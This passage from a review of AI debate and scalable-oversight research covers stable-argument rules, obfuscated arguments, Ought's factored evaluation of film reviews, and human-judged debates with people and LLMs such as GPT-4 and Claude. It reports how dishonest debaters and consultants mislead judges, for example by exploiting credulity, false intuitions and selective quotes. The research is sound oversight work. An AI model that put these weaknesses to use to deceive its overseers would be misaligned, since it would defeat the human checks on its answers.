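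To guarantee that honest provers can win, the 2025 rules therefore require a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρ* times *ε*. A low *ρ* means that small doubts about the parts can't turn into a large doubt about the whole. The proof with 100 lemmas has a *ρ* of 100. (The preprint's first definition of stability contained a mistake that invalidated its main theorem. Three researchers who joined the project later found it, and the version from July 2026 corrects it.)

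A majority vote is much more stable. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers, a majority, support some conclusion. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Anyone who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake, and *ρ* is about 4.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues turned this idea into simpler rules under which Bob doesn't estimate anything. Either he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses immediately, or he picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters. If Alice claims only 50 of the 99 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob can object to that without reading any of the papers.

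If Alice's answer is false, one such debate catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With five levels of majority votes over 99 subclaims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, but around a thousand debates give a good chance of finding an error. Unlike the 2025 result, this guarantee holds for every individual question. Bob has a winning strategy that doesn't depend on what Alice does.

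The savings disappear when every step has to be right. A claim that depends on both of its subclaims has a *ρ* of 2, so the chance of catching an error after *d* levels is 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, the same chance a guessing debater had in Barnes and Christiano's logic example.

Li and colleagues also proved that, under any rules, the number of questions still has to grow with *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. This partly confirms the 2020 conclusion that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive many flaws. Li and colleagues leave open whether an honest Bob could exploit other knowledge he shares with Alice.

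The same problem arises without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single untrusted AI system prove its answer to a judge who makes only a few spot checks. One version of their method works when a small share of wrong judgements can't change the result. They cite a proof that no method of this kind can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

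Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through repetition, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges but does little for a proof that depends on a false lemma, because adding judges doesn't make the lemma true.

### Barnes's reply in 2025

Soon after Brown-Cohen and Irving's post appeared, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In a later comment she wrote that the new rules don't solve the examples from the 2020 update. Stability, as she understood it, excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

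Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked whether she had already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. She said she had always thought of it that way. The 2020 update was about how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and it did not rule out that a judge could stay safe by ignoring both.

Irving agreed with her first comment, and he and Brown-Cohen had written that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. They had shown that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But someone still has to find that evidence, and a judge has to be able to tell that the pieces are independent, since ten papers that reuse the same faulty dataset count as only one piece of evidence.

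The 2025 rules are a substantial improvement for a developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding lies, because an honest opponent no longer has to solve an impossible problem. They help much less with Barnes and Christiano's original goal of learning everything the AI system knows. A system that knows something true but can support it only with a long, fragile argument will lose, and it will learn in training not to make that argument.

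Barnes also conceded two points that weaken the 2020 result. She found it "definitely plausible" that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. And she thought the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

The first concession matters because the logic example assumes an endless supply of unsettled statements. A physicist who understands icebergs well enough to be sure of the answer usually knows much about the surrounding claims too. In a tree with 32 leaves, a debater who picks the right branch 90% of the time at each step finds a single error in 59% of debates, while one who guesses finds it in 3%. Physics puzzles may not contain enough claims that an expert can only guess at to fill a large tree.

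The second would be encouraging for debate in subjects like medicine or history, where experts often have several separate reasons to believe something. In the debate about the pipes, the honest side had an excellent independent reason, the impossibility of perpetual motion, but the rules gave that side no good way to use it.

Barnes still thought it was easy to find cases where no compact and stable argument exists. One example, which she credits to Christiano, is a system that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may infer what a sentence means from patterns across millions of others, and it can't lay those patterns out for a judge.

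She also hoped for rules that reward debaters for arguing from their own understanding. An expert who knows a subject through its main concepts can often tell at once that a proposed lemma is wrong, even in a proof that needs every lemma. If a judge could verify that the debaters have this ability for a particular argument, the judge could trust that argument without requiring stability, but nobody in the discussion knew how to verify this.

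Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments are available by having debaters argue whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook writer would find natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

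## Ought's experiment in judging each step separately

A judge who descends to a single leaf of an obfuscated argument can miss the error, because the false leaf is probably somewhere else. If different people checked every step of the tree, nobody would have to know where the error was. William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published an experiment of this kind in January 2020, almost a year before Barnes and Christiano described how to build obfuscated arguments. The Ought team wanted to know whether people who each see only a small piece of an argument can together judge it correctly. They called this stepwise method factored evaluation.

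### From music reviews to film reviews

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the earlier attempts. The lab had first asked people to complete large tasks by splitting them into small ones, but any task of interesting complexity needed an enormous tree. In March 2019 it switched to checking answers, which is often easier than producing them. (Anyone can check a finished Sudoku.)

The first version was a game about music reviews. Two experts read a review and gave competing answers to a question such as what the reviewer thought of the album. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' two answers to it and could ask further questions.

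These trees also became unmanageable. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without settling the original question. The team then tried a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on a single path to explore and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. This resembles descent, except that both sides have to agree on the path.

The team had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the strategies players found suited only this game and these reviews. Saunders suggested having the experts write out a complete argument first and check it afterwards. The 2020 experiment did roughly that, with argument trees small enough to finish.

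### How the experiment worked

An expert read a randomly chosen film review from Roger Ebert's website and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this verdict counted as the right answer. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, out of subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

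Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and the supporting quotes were attached to those.

Different people judged different steps of a depth-2 tree. Some saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Everyone gave a percentage and a short explanation, without reading the review. The average tree had 4.2 steps, one for the root and about three for the subclaims.

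At least four people rated each step. Ought took a percentile of their ratings and compared it with a threshold. For example, if four people rate a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a 50% threshold. A tree passed only if all its steps passed.

People judge every step in the tree instead of following a chosen path as in a descent, so no error is missed because its branch was never opened. The drawbacks are that this takes more judgments and that the experts can't answer each other after they have finished the tree.

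### How often the judges were right

The team made trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of the 49 root claims, 24 were true and 25 false. Participants made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

Without any evidence, participants did no better than chance. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose true or false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. They evidently couldn't guess the answers from how the claims sounded.

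Ought particularly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so it cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. After seeing the data, the team chose the percentile and threshold for each depth that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision above 80%.

| Tree depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
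|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The published counts add up to 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 and to 49 at depth 2, although the team wrote that it had restricted the analysis to 49.)

At depth 2 the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

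Choosing the settings afterwards makes the method look better than it is. Depth 0 gives a rough idea of how much better, because participants had no information to judge from there and the same procedure still raised accuracy to 0.55. The results at depths 1 and 2 are high enough that the judges probably learned something from the evidence.

The experiment did not show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. The method was right about 34 of 49 claims at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and the depth-2 judges had a slight advantage. When they judged a root claim, they could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while depth-1 judges had 200 of each. (Some of the extra characters were standard wording that told them nothing.)

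This comparison matters because deeper trees are meant to let people judge claims that a few quotes can't settle. Ought suggested that depths 1 and 2 may be too similar to show a difference. It hoped a depth-5 tree would eventually do clearly better than a depth-2 one, but it never tested trees that deep.

### Judges who disagreed and mostly believed

The table's settings for depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest rating. In effect, one rating below 23% among the roughly 32 on a claim's tree was enough to reject the claim.

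Other settings gave much worse results. The counts in the last three rows below follow from the rates that the team published.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
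| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Only a few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy. Someone who chose a sensible-looking rule in advance, such as taking the median judge, could easily have concluded that the method barely works.

The results depended so much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert thought the claim was false. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim looked false to nearly everyone.

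Averaging the ratings would therefore have let more false claims through. The most sceptical judge was more useful, presumably because they had sometimes noticed a real gap. But a sceptical judge may also have misread the step. If each rating on a true tree independently had just under a 3% chance of falling below the threshold, 32 ratings would be enough to reduce recall to 42%.

Relying on the lowest rating also makes the result depend on the number of judges, which varied from step to step. Twelve judges are more likely to include a sceptic than four, even when the steps are equally good. Ought listed the uneven numbers among the experiment's flaws, along with choosing the settings after seeing the data.

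### Why false claims got through

To study individual mistakes, the team used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted twelve true claims that failed and nine false claims that passed, although its published rates imply eight.

One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. The expert supported it with four subclaims:

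- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Someone who assumes that all four subclaims are true will probably accept the root claim. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of them is that he was glad about the politics in particular. The second expert couldn't point this out, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review, and reviewers rarely list what they aren't excited about.

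Ought doesn't name the film, but it is probably Zhang Yimou's *To Live*. Ebert writes in his review that the director "stands apart from all the political currents" and welcomes the new films from China as history being written. If this is the right review, the quoted phrase might have been a useful rebuttal, but a judge would still have had to work out what it implied about why Ebert was excited.

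Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine trees. The team proposed letting the second expert write claims as rebuttals, which could have their own supporting quotes and rebuttals. This would probably have helped judges notice the missing evidence, since one sentence is enough to explain the problem, but it would also have made the trees larger.

The same tree shows how hard it could be to judge a single step. A judge had to keep four subclaims in mind, notice that "the film is spreading" and "the film's political statement is spreading" are different claims, and realise that nothing connected them. Stepwise evaluation is supposed to give each person an easy job, but this step required close reading. The team found steps of this complexity in eight of the nine trees and thought that smaller steps and more practice would help.

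In another tree, the root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The two supporting quotes described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant they were adults behaving like children. One activist had graduated from college, and other details in the review suggested they were too old for high school.

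But those details were scattered, and the rebuttal could contain only 200 characters, while a whole review might have 5,000. The team estimated that in typical cases like this, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the supporting quote alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review. A 300-character rebuttal would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases no short passage would have worked.

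The second expert knew that the claim was false and exactly why, but the judge had too little to read to see that it was false. Obfuscation did not cause this failure, since the expert knew more than the honest side did in the debate about the two pipes.

### Why true claims failed

For eight of the twelve true claims that failed, a mistake by the expert who built the tree contributed to the failure. Some experts didn't give clear enough evidence, some worded a claim ambiguously, and some chose a subclaim more specific than necessary.

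Under weakest-link scoring, this last mistake can make a true root claim fail. For example, an expert might support the true claim that a reviewer liked the acting with the subclaim that the reviewer praised every member of the cast. If the review praises only the two leads, judges will rightly reject the subclaim, and the root claim will fail with it.

For six of the twelve, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree. The team's example is a paragraph about a film's heroine, Ruth, who has to put up with an old racist at work, a man who revs his truck in traffic and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence states that the film is good, but the paragraph's overall tone is warm towards it. The team expected larger trees to help with such cases, and they might, but an expert would still have to break a paragraph's tone into separate claims that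 a stranger could check.

Some of these failures may not have been the judges' fault. The team thought that three of the passing claims counted as false were not necessarily false, and that five of the failing claims counted as true were ambiguous. If the expected answer was doubtful in eight out of 21 cases, the published accuracy may understate how well the judges did. Having several people review each root claim first would have helped.

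### How mistakes add up

Larger trees give judges more chances to reject a sound step. If judges approve each sound step 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a true tree with 4.2 steps passes with probability 0.9<sup>4.2</sup>, or about 64%. A true tree with 30 steps passes about 4% of the time. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics trees was roughly that size when it was less than half expanded.

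Now suppose that a false tree has a single bad step, and that judges mistakenly approve this step half the time.

| Steps in the tree | True tree passes | False tree passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 4.2 | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 35% | 19% |
| 30 | 4% | 2% |

True trees pass 1.8 times as often as false ones at every size. As the tree grows, the judges reject almost everything, and the few trees that pass are no more trustworthy than a single step would be. To pass a true tree with a million steps 90% of the time, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in ten million.

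The film reviews don't show this effect directly. Recall was slightly higher at depth 2 than at depth 1, despite the extra steps, but the team had fitted different settings to each depth.

Voting would help a lot if judges made independent mistakes. A majority of seven judges who are each wrong 10% of the time is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, and a true tree with 30 steps would then pass 92% of the time. Ought had already concluded in 2019 that several people should do each piece of work and vote on the result. But the judges of the activists tree all saw the same misleading quotes, and people misled by the same evidence tend to make the same mistake. Screening judges as strictly as OpenAI did might have reduced the disagreement, but even a careful reader couldn't have learned the activists' ages from those quotes.

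Weakest-link scoring also loses the benefit of having several independent reasons for a conclusion. If an expert gives five good reasons and any three would be enough, the tree still fails when judges reject one. A rule that weighted subclaims by importance would reject fewer true claims, but someone would have to judge how important each subclaim is.

### The whole tree or one path

With descent, the judge rules on only one leaf, so mistakes don't add up in the same way. Suppose again that the judge approves each sound step 90% of the time. If a dishonest opponent blindly picks one of the 30 steps in a true tree, the honest debater wins 90% of the time, compared with 4% when judges must approve every step.

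But a dishonest opponent won't pick a path at random. One who could predict the judge's mistakes perfectly would win whenever the tree contained at least one, and the honest debater's chance of winning would fall back to 4%. Real opponents would fall somewhere between random choice and perfect prediction. The film review experiment provides no evidence on how well they can predict a judge's mistakes, because nobody in it chose a path.

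Judging the whole tree has the advantage when the root is false and nobody knows where the error is, because someone will look at the false step and the argument fails if they recognise the problem. But the steps of an obfuscated argument seem plausible even to the debaters, so a lay judge may well approve the false one.

The number of judgments also grows with the size of the tree. A depth-2 tree about a single film review took about 32 judgments. At the same rate, the leaves of the ten-level tree with four subclaims per claim would take nearly eight million judgments.

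### How far the results apply

The experts had an easier task than debaters would, because they chose their own claims and were told to pick ones that a depth-2 tree would support well. A debater has to defend an answer to somebody else's question. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and the trees were so small that each claim had to stay close to the text. The team didn't think its results applied to a broad range of claims.

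The argument trees for false claims may also have been too weak. The team noted that untrained experts could be worse at supporting false claims than true ones, but it hadn't checked whether they were. A practised liar might have convinced judges of more false claims, especially judges who already tended to believe what they read.

Because there were so few participants, many judged several steps from the same tree, and what they remembered could have influenced their ratings. The team avoided this where it could and excluded judgments from people who said their memory had influenced them. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the experiment, though the team doubted that this made much difference.

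It is hard to say how much of the poor performance was due to using film reviews. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah didn't conclude much from the low accuracy at depth 2 and thought the method could do better on questions with clearer answers. The team suspected the wide disagreement came partly from an unclear task, and suggested trying a simpler one, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. Arithmetic would remove the irony and scattered context, but those are also common in the material people would want help with.

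Ought stopped running these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers review literature. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai later commented there that the results didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments the team had talked about.

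In 2022, Ought gave a partial explanation while answering questions from the public. It said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly.

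## Human-judged debates and critiques after 2020

Ought's judges had to assess claims about a film review after reading only a few hundred characters of it. Most later researchers also used questions about a text, because anyone who has read the text is an expert on it compared with someone who hasn't. But none of the later debates described here used an argument tree. The judge read the whole exchange, and no rule required the debaters to continue on a single disputed subclaim.

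### Arguments that didn't help readers

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three passages copied from the story. The writers worked independently, so neither side responded to the other.

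The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could always search the story. For some questions they also saw the copied passages, for others they saw both the passages and the arguments, and for the rest they had only the story.

With the story alone, the workers chose correctly 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The passages raised this slightly, to 72–74%. Adding the arguments as well brought no further improvement, with accuracy at 68–72%.

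In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more passages attached. Each extra passage raised the chance by about four percentage points.

Real debaters reply to each other, so the team added rebuttals in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The team also chose its judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could abstain if unsure.

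With the story and the passages, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also read both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The team then increased the penalty for wrong answers, so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Under this rule, judges gave wrong answers about 13–14% of the time, with or without the arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

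Two rounds allow one objection but no reply to it, so these experiments can't show whether following a dispute further would have helped. The judges could also look for the answer themselves, which a lay judge in a physics debate can't do.

### An opponent compared with a lone adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of questions but hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging.

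A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted these quotes to show that they matched the story word for word. A debater could still quote selectively, but couldn't invent a quote. Verified quotes are therefore partly like the leaves of an argument tree, because the judge can accept them without trusting either side.

After each round, the judge could ask questions and had to say how likely each answer was. They could then stop or give up a small part of their score for another round.

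Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge unopposed. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knew this could happen. Consultants had twice as much space as a debater, so judges could receive the same total length of argument under both methods. Consultancy is an interactive version of the harder baseline the OpenAI team had planned in 2019.

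Consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of training an AI system on the ratings of people who can't check its answers. An ordinary AI assistant may be right much more than half the time, so a method that beats consultancy may not beat asking the assistant.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story compared with 5.8%. (The team started the consultancies months after the debates, but the difference remained just about significant after it allowed for who was judging.)

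Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed less evidence because a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent can't refute it. A judge who follows one path down an argument tree relies on the same inference for the branches that nobody explored. The finding gives that inference some indirect support, though these judges could read the whole debate and see which claims the opponent had not challenged.

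The team didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. That is encouraging, but errors are easy to find in a debate about a short story. The answer rarely depends on a long chain of steps, and the honest debater can search the whole story for the relevant line, while the physics debaters had no text to search.

### AI debaters and human judges

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the expert. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 often reused quotes and was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

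A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a stronger result. The team used the newer GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and had at most 900 words. The judges again saw verified quotes but not the story. The team trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

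These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. They were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript.

Khan and colleagues point out that the 2018 proposal was stricter, since its judge would rule on only one component of the argument. Their result shows that people can often weigh 900 words of argument correctly when the quotes are reliable. It doesn't show how well they would do if they had to decide the whole debate on its last dispute, or if the full argument were too long to read.

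### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 because people have stronger feelings about them than about an obscure science fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics to judge the debates. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, citing sources, and the judge could question them during three rounds.

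Even someone with broadly correct views could get these claims wrong. For example, a person who believes that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

Judges were correct 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With a consultant, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change was the net result of large changes in both directions. Judges who started with the wrong answer ended up right 75% of the time when a consultant correctly contradicted them, but judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant wrongly contradicted them.

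Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran debates with no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge read one debate of three short turns per side and couldn't ask questions. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject.

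Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but didn't improve with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because the debate condition had fewer than a hundred judges, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Combining judgments helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate with each other after reading it, but this did not improve accuracy.

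### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge could check | Could the judge ask questions? | Comparison | Correct in comparison | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Writers | The story, for 90 seconds | No | Story and passages | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Writers | The story, for 5 minutes | No | Story and passages | 74.8% | 72.2% |
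| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotes | Yes | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotes | In one version | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations | Yes | Consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | No | Consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% |

(The two-turn figures are for judges with only a weak incentive to abstain.)

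The null and positive results may not conflict, because the researchers compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the best passages from both sides. The other teams tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert.

Khan and colleagues have some evidence connecting the two, although it comes from an AI judge. The judge did worst with arguments alone, better with arguments and quotes, and best with quotes alone. Free prose evidently made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead. If people behave the same way, an opponent may be useful mainly for showing the judge the right quotes. That would be encouraging for argument trees, which are supposed to lead the judge to something small and checkable. In the pilot for their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues had people judge from the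 quotes without the arguments or the story, but they used the pilot to choose judges and set a time limit.

Michael and colleagues conjectured three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues hadn't: their judges could ask questions, their debates had no fixed length, and the story was hidden.

Questions from the judge don't seem necessary, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy without them. Unlimited length doesn't seem necessary either. Michael and colleagues thought debaters would lie less if the judge could always ask for another round, but the debates with 88% accuracy stopped after three rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

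Hiding the story is the most plausible explanation of the three. Judges who could search the story were right about three quarters of the time without any arguments, so a debate could add less. They could also ignore the debaters, and many did. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate this effect.

Better judges probably helped, but effort can't be the whole explanation. In a pilot for the single-turn experiment, accuracy was about the same with a 60-second time limit as with a 120-second one, and the carefully chosen judges in the two-turn experiment gained nothing from arguments either.

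The evidence on debating skill is also mixed. Judges did better with student debaters than with GPT-4, but the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The freelance writers' arguments were not obviously weak, since two readers rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average.

### How sure the judges were, and how they went wrong

A judge is well calibrated if the answers they call 80% likely are right 80% of the time. Calibration matters a lot for argument trees because Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the leaves. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

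Overconfidence can cancel out much of the benefit of being right. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gives an answer 95% loses 0.07 points if it is right and 4.32 if it is wrong. A judge who always says 95% and is right 74% of the time averages about −1.2, worse than the −1 from always saying 50%. Judges actually averaged −1.24 in consultancies and −0.89 in debates.

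By contrast, judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were generally too cautious. When they were at least 75% sure, they were right 94% of the time. Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence again, mostly when judges were more than 80% sure, although debate reduced it. Their judges' average squared error was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, while always saying 50% would give an error of 0.25. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the most confident 28% of judges were right only 75% of the time.

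These differences may be due to the subject matter. People may realize how little they know about a story they haven't read, but be less aware of what they don't know when they already have an opinion. Nobody has tested this directly, and the judges also differed in how much training they had.

Michael and colleagues went through every debate that the judge got wrong. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates, some with more than one problem:

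- In 11, the honest debater didn't use important evidence.
- In nine, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In eight, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer their latest reasoning.
- In seven, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition.

The most common problem in failed consultancies was that the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found much the same pattern, and in their debates most errors occurred because the honest debater chose quotes badly.

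Descent would probably reduce some of these mistakes and make others worse. A judge who reads one short round is less likely to miss a clear argument. But a dishonest debater who can choose the path could exploit the judge's false intuitions more. An honest debater who picks the wrong branch may also never get back to the right one, whereas in a free-text debate they can raise overlooked evidence later.

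### Judging a critique of a critique

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of recursion with people, although it had no debaters. Ought had switched to checking answers because that is often easier than producing them. Wen, Lou and colleagues asked whether checking a critique is also easier than writing one, and whether this continues at higher levels of critique.

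They worked with 32 annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, who answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects from Chinese exams. Each question went through several stages:

1. Two annotators answer the question and explain their reasoning.
2. Two annotators each read both answers, write a critique of them and give their own answer.
3. An annotator reads the answers and the critiques, writes a critique of the critiques and gives a final answer.
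4. In two subjects, a further annotator reads two of these second-level critiques, along with everything before them, and does the same again.

Annotators could spend up to 20 minutes on each stage. At every stage they could still see the original question and any text it was about.

One example in the guidelines shows how this can make the work easier. Two annotators answer a reading question about which option doesn't reflect the value of passing on traditional crafts. One chooses the option about farm tools. The other chooses the option about medical pottery, because the text mentions pottery only for cooking and daily life. A critic confirms this mismatch and explains why the farm tools do count. The next reader can then compare one phrase with one line of text instead of searching the whole essay.

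Accuracy rose at every stage in all five subjects. In Chinese reading, the time per question also fell, from 18 minutes for an answer to 14 for a critique and 10 for a critique of critiques. In maths, it stayed at about 15 minutes.

Someone who critiques critiques benefits from four earlier pieces of work, so they ought to do better than a person working alone. Wen and colleagues therefore compared these critics' results with those of majority votes that took about the same total effort.

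| Subject | One answer | Vote among answers | One critique | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Maths | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

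Voting accounts for much of the improvement. One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, and critiquing the critiques beat a vote among critiques by less than two questions in four of the five subjects and by somewhat more in maths. The further level of critique reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in maths, about two questions ahead of the best vote in each.

Recursion has an advantage over voting because it leaves the last person with less to do. A third-level critique on an English question took 14 minutes, while an answer took 18. All the work behind the critique took nearly two hours, but most of that time wouldn't matter if an AI system did the earlier stages.

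Wen and colleagues tested this with harder questions, on which two sizes of the AI model Qwen2.5 did better than the annotators. The AI wrote the answers and lower-level critiques, and a person did only the last step.

| Questions and model | Person alone | AI's answers | Person judges AI's answers | Person judges AI's critiques | Person judges AI's critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
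| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
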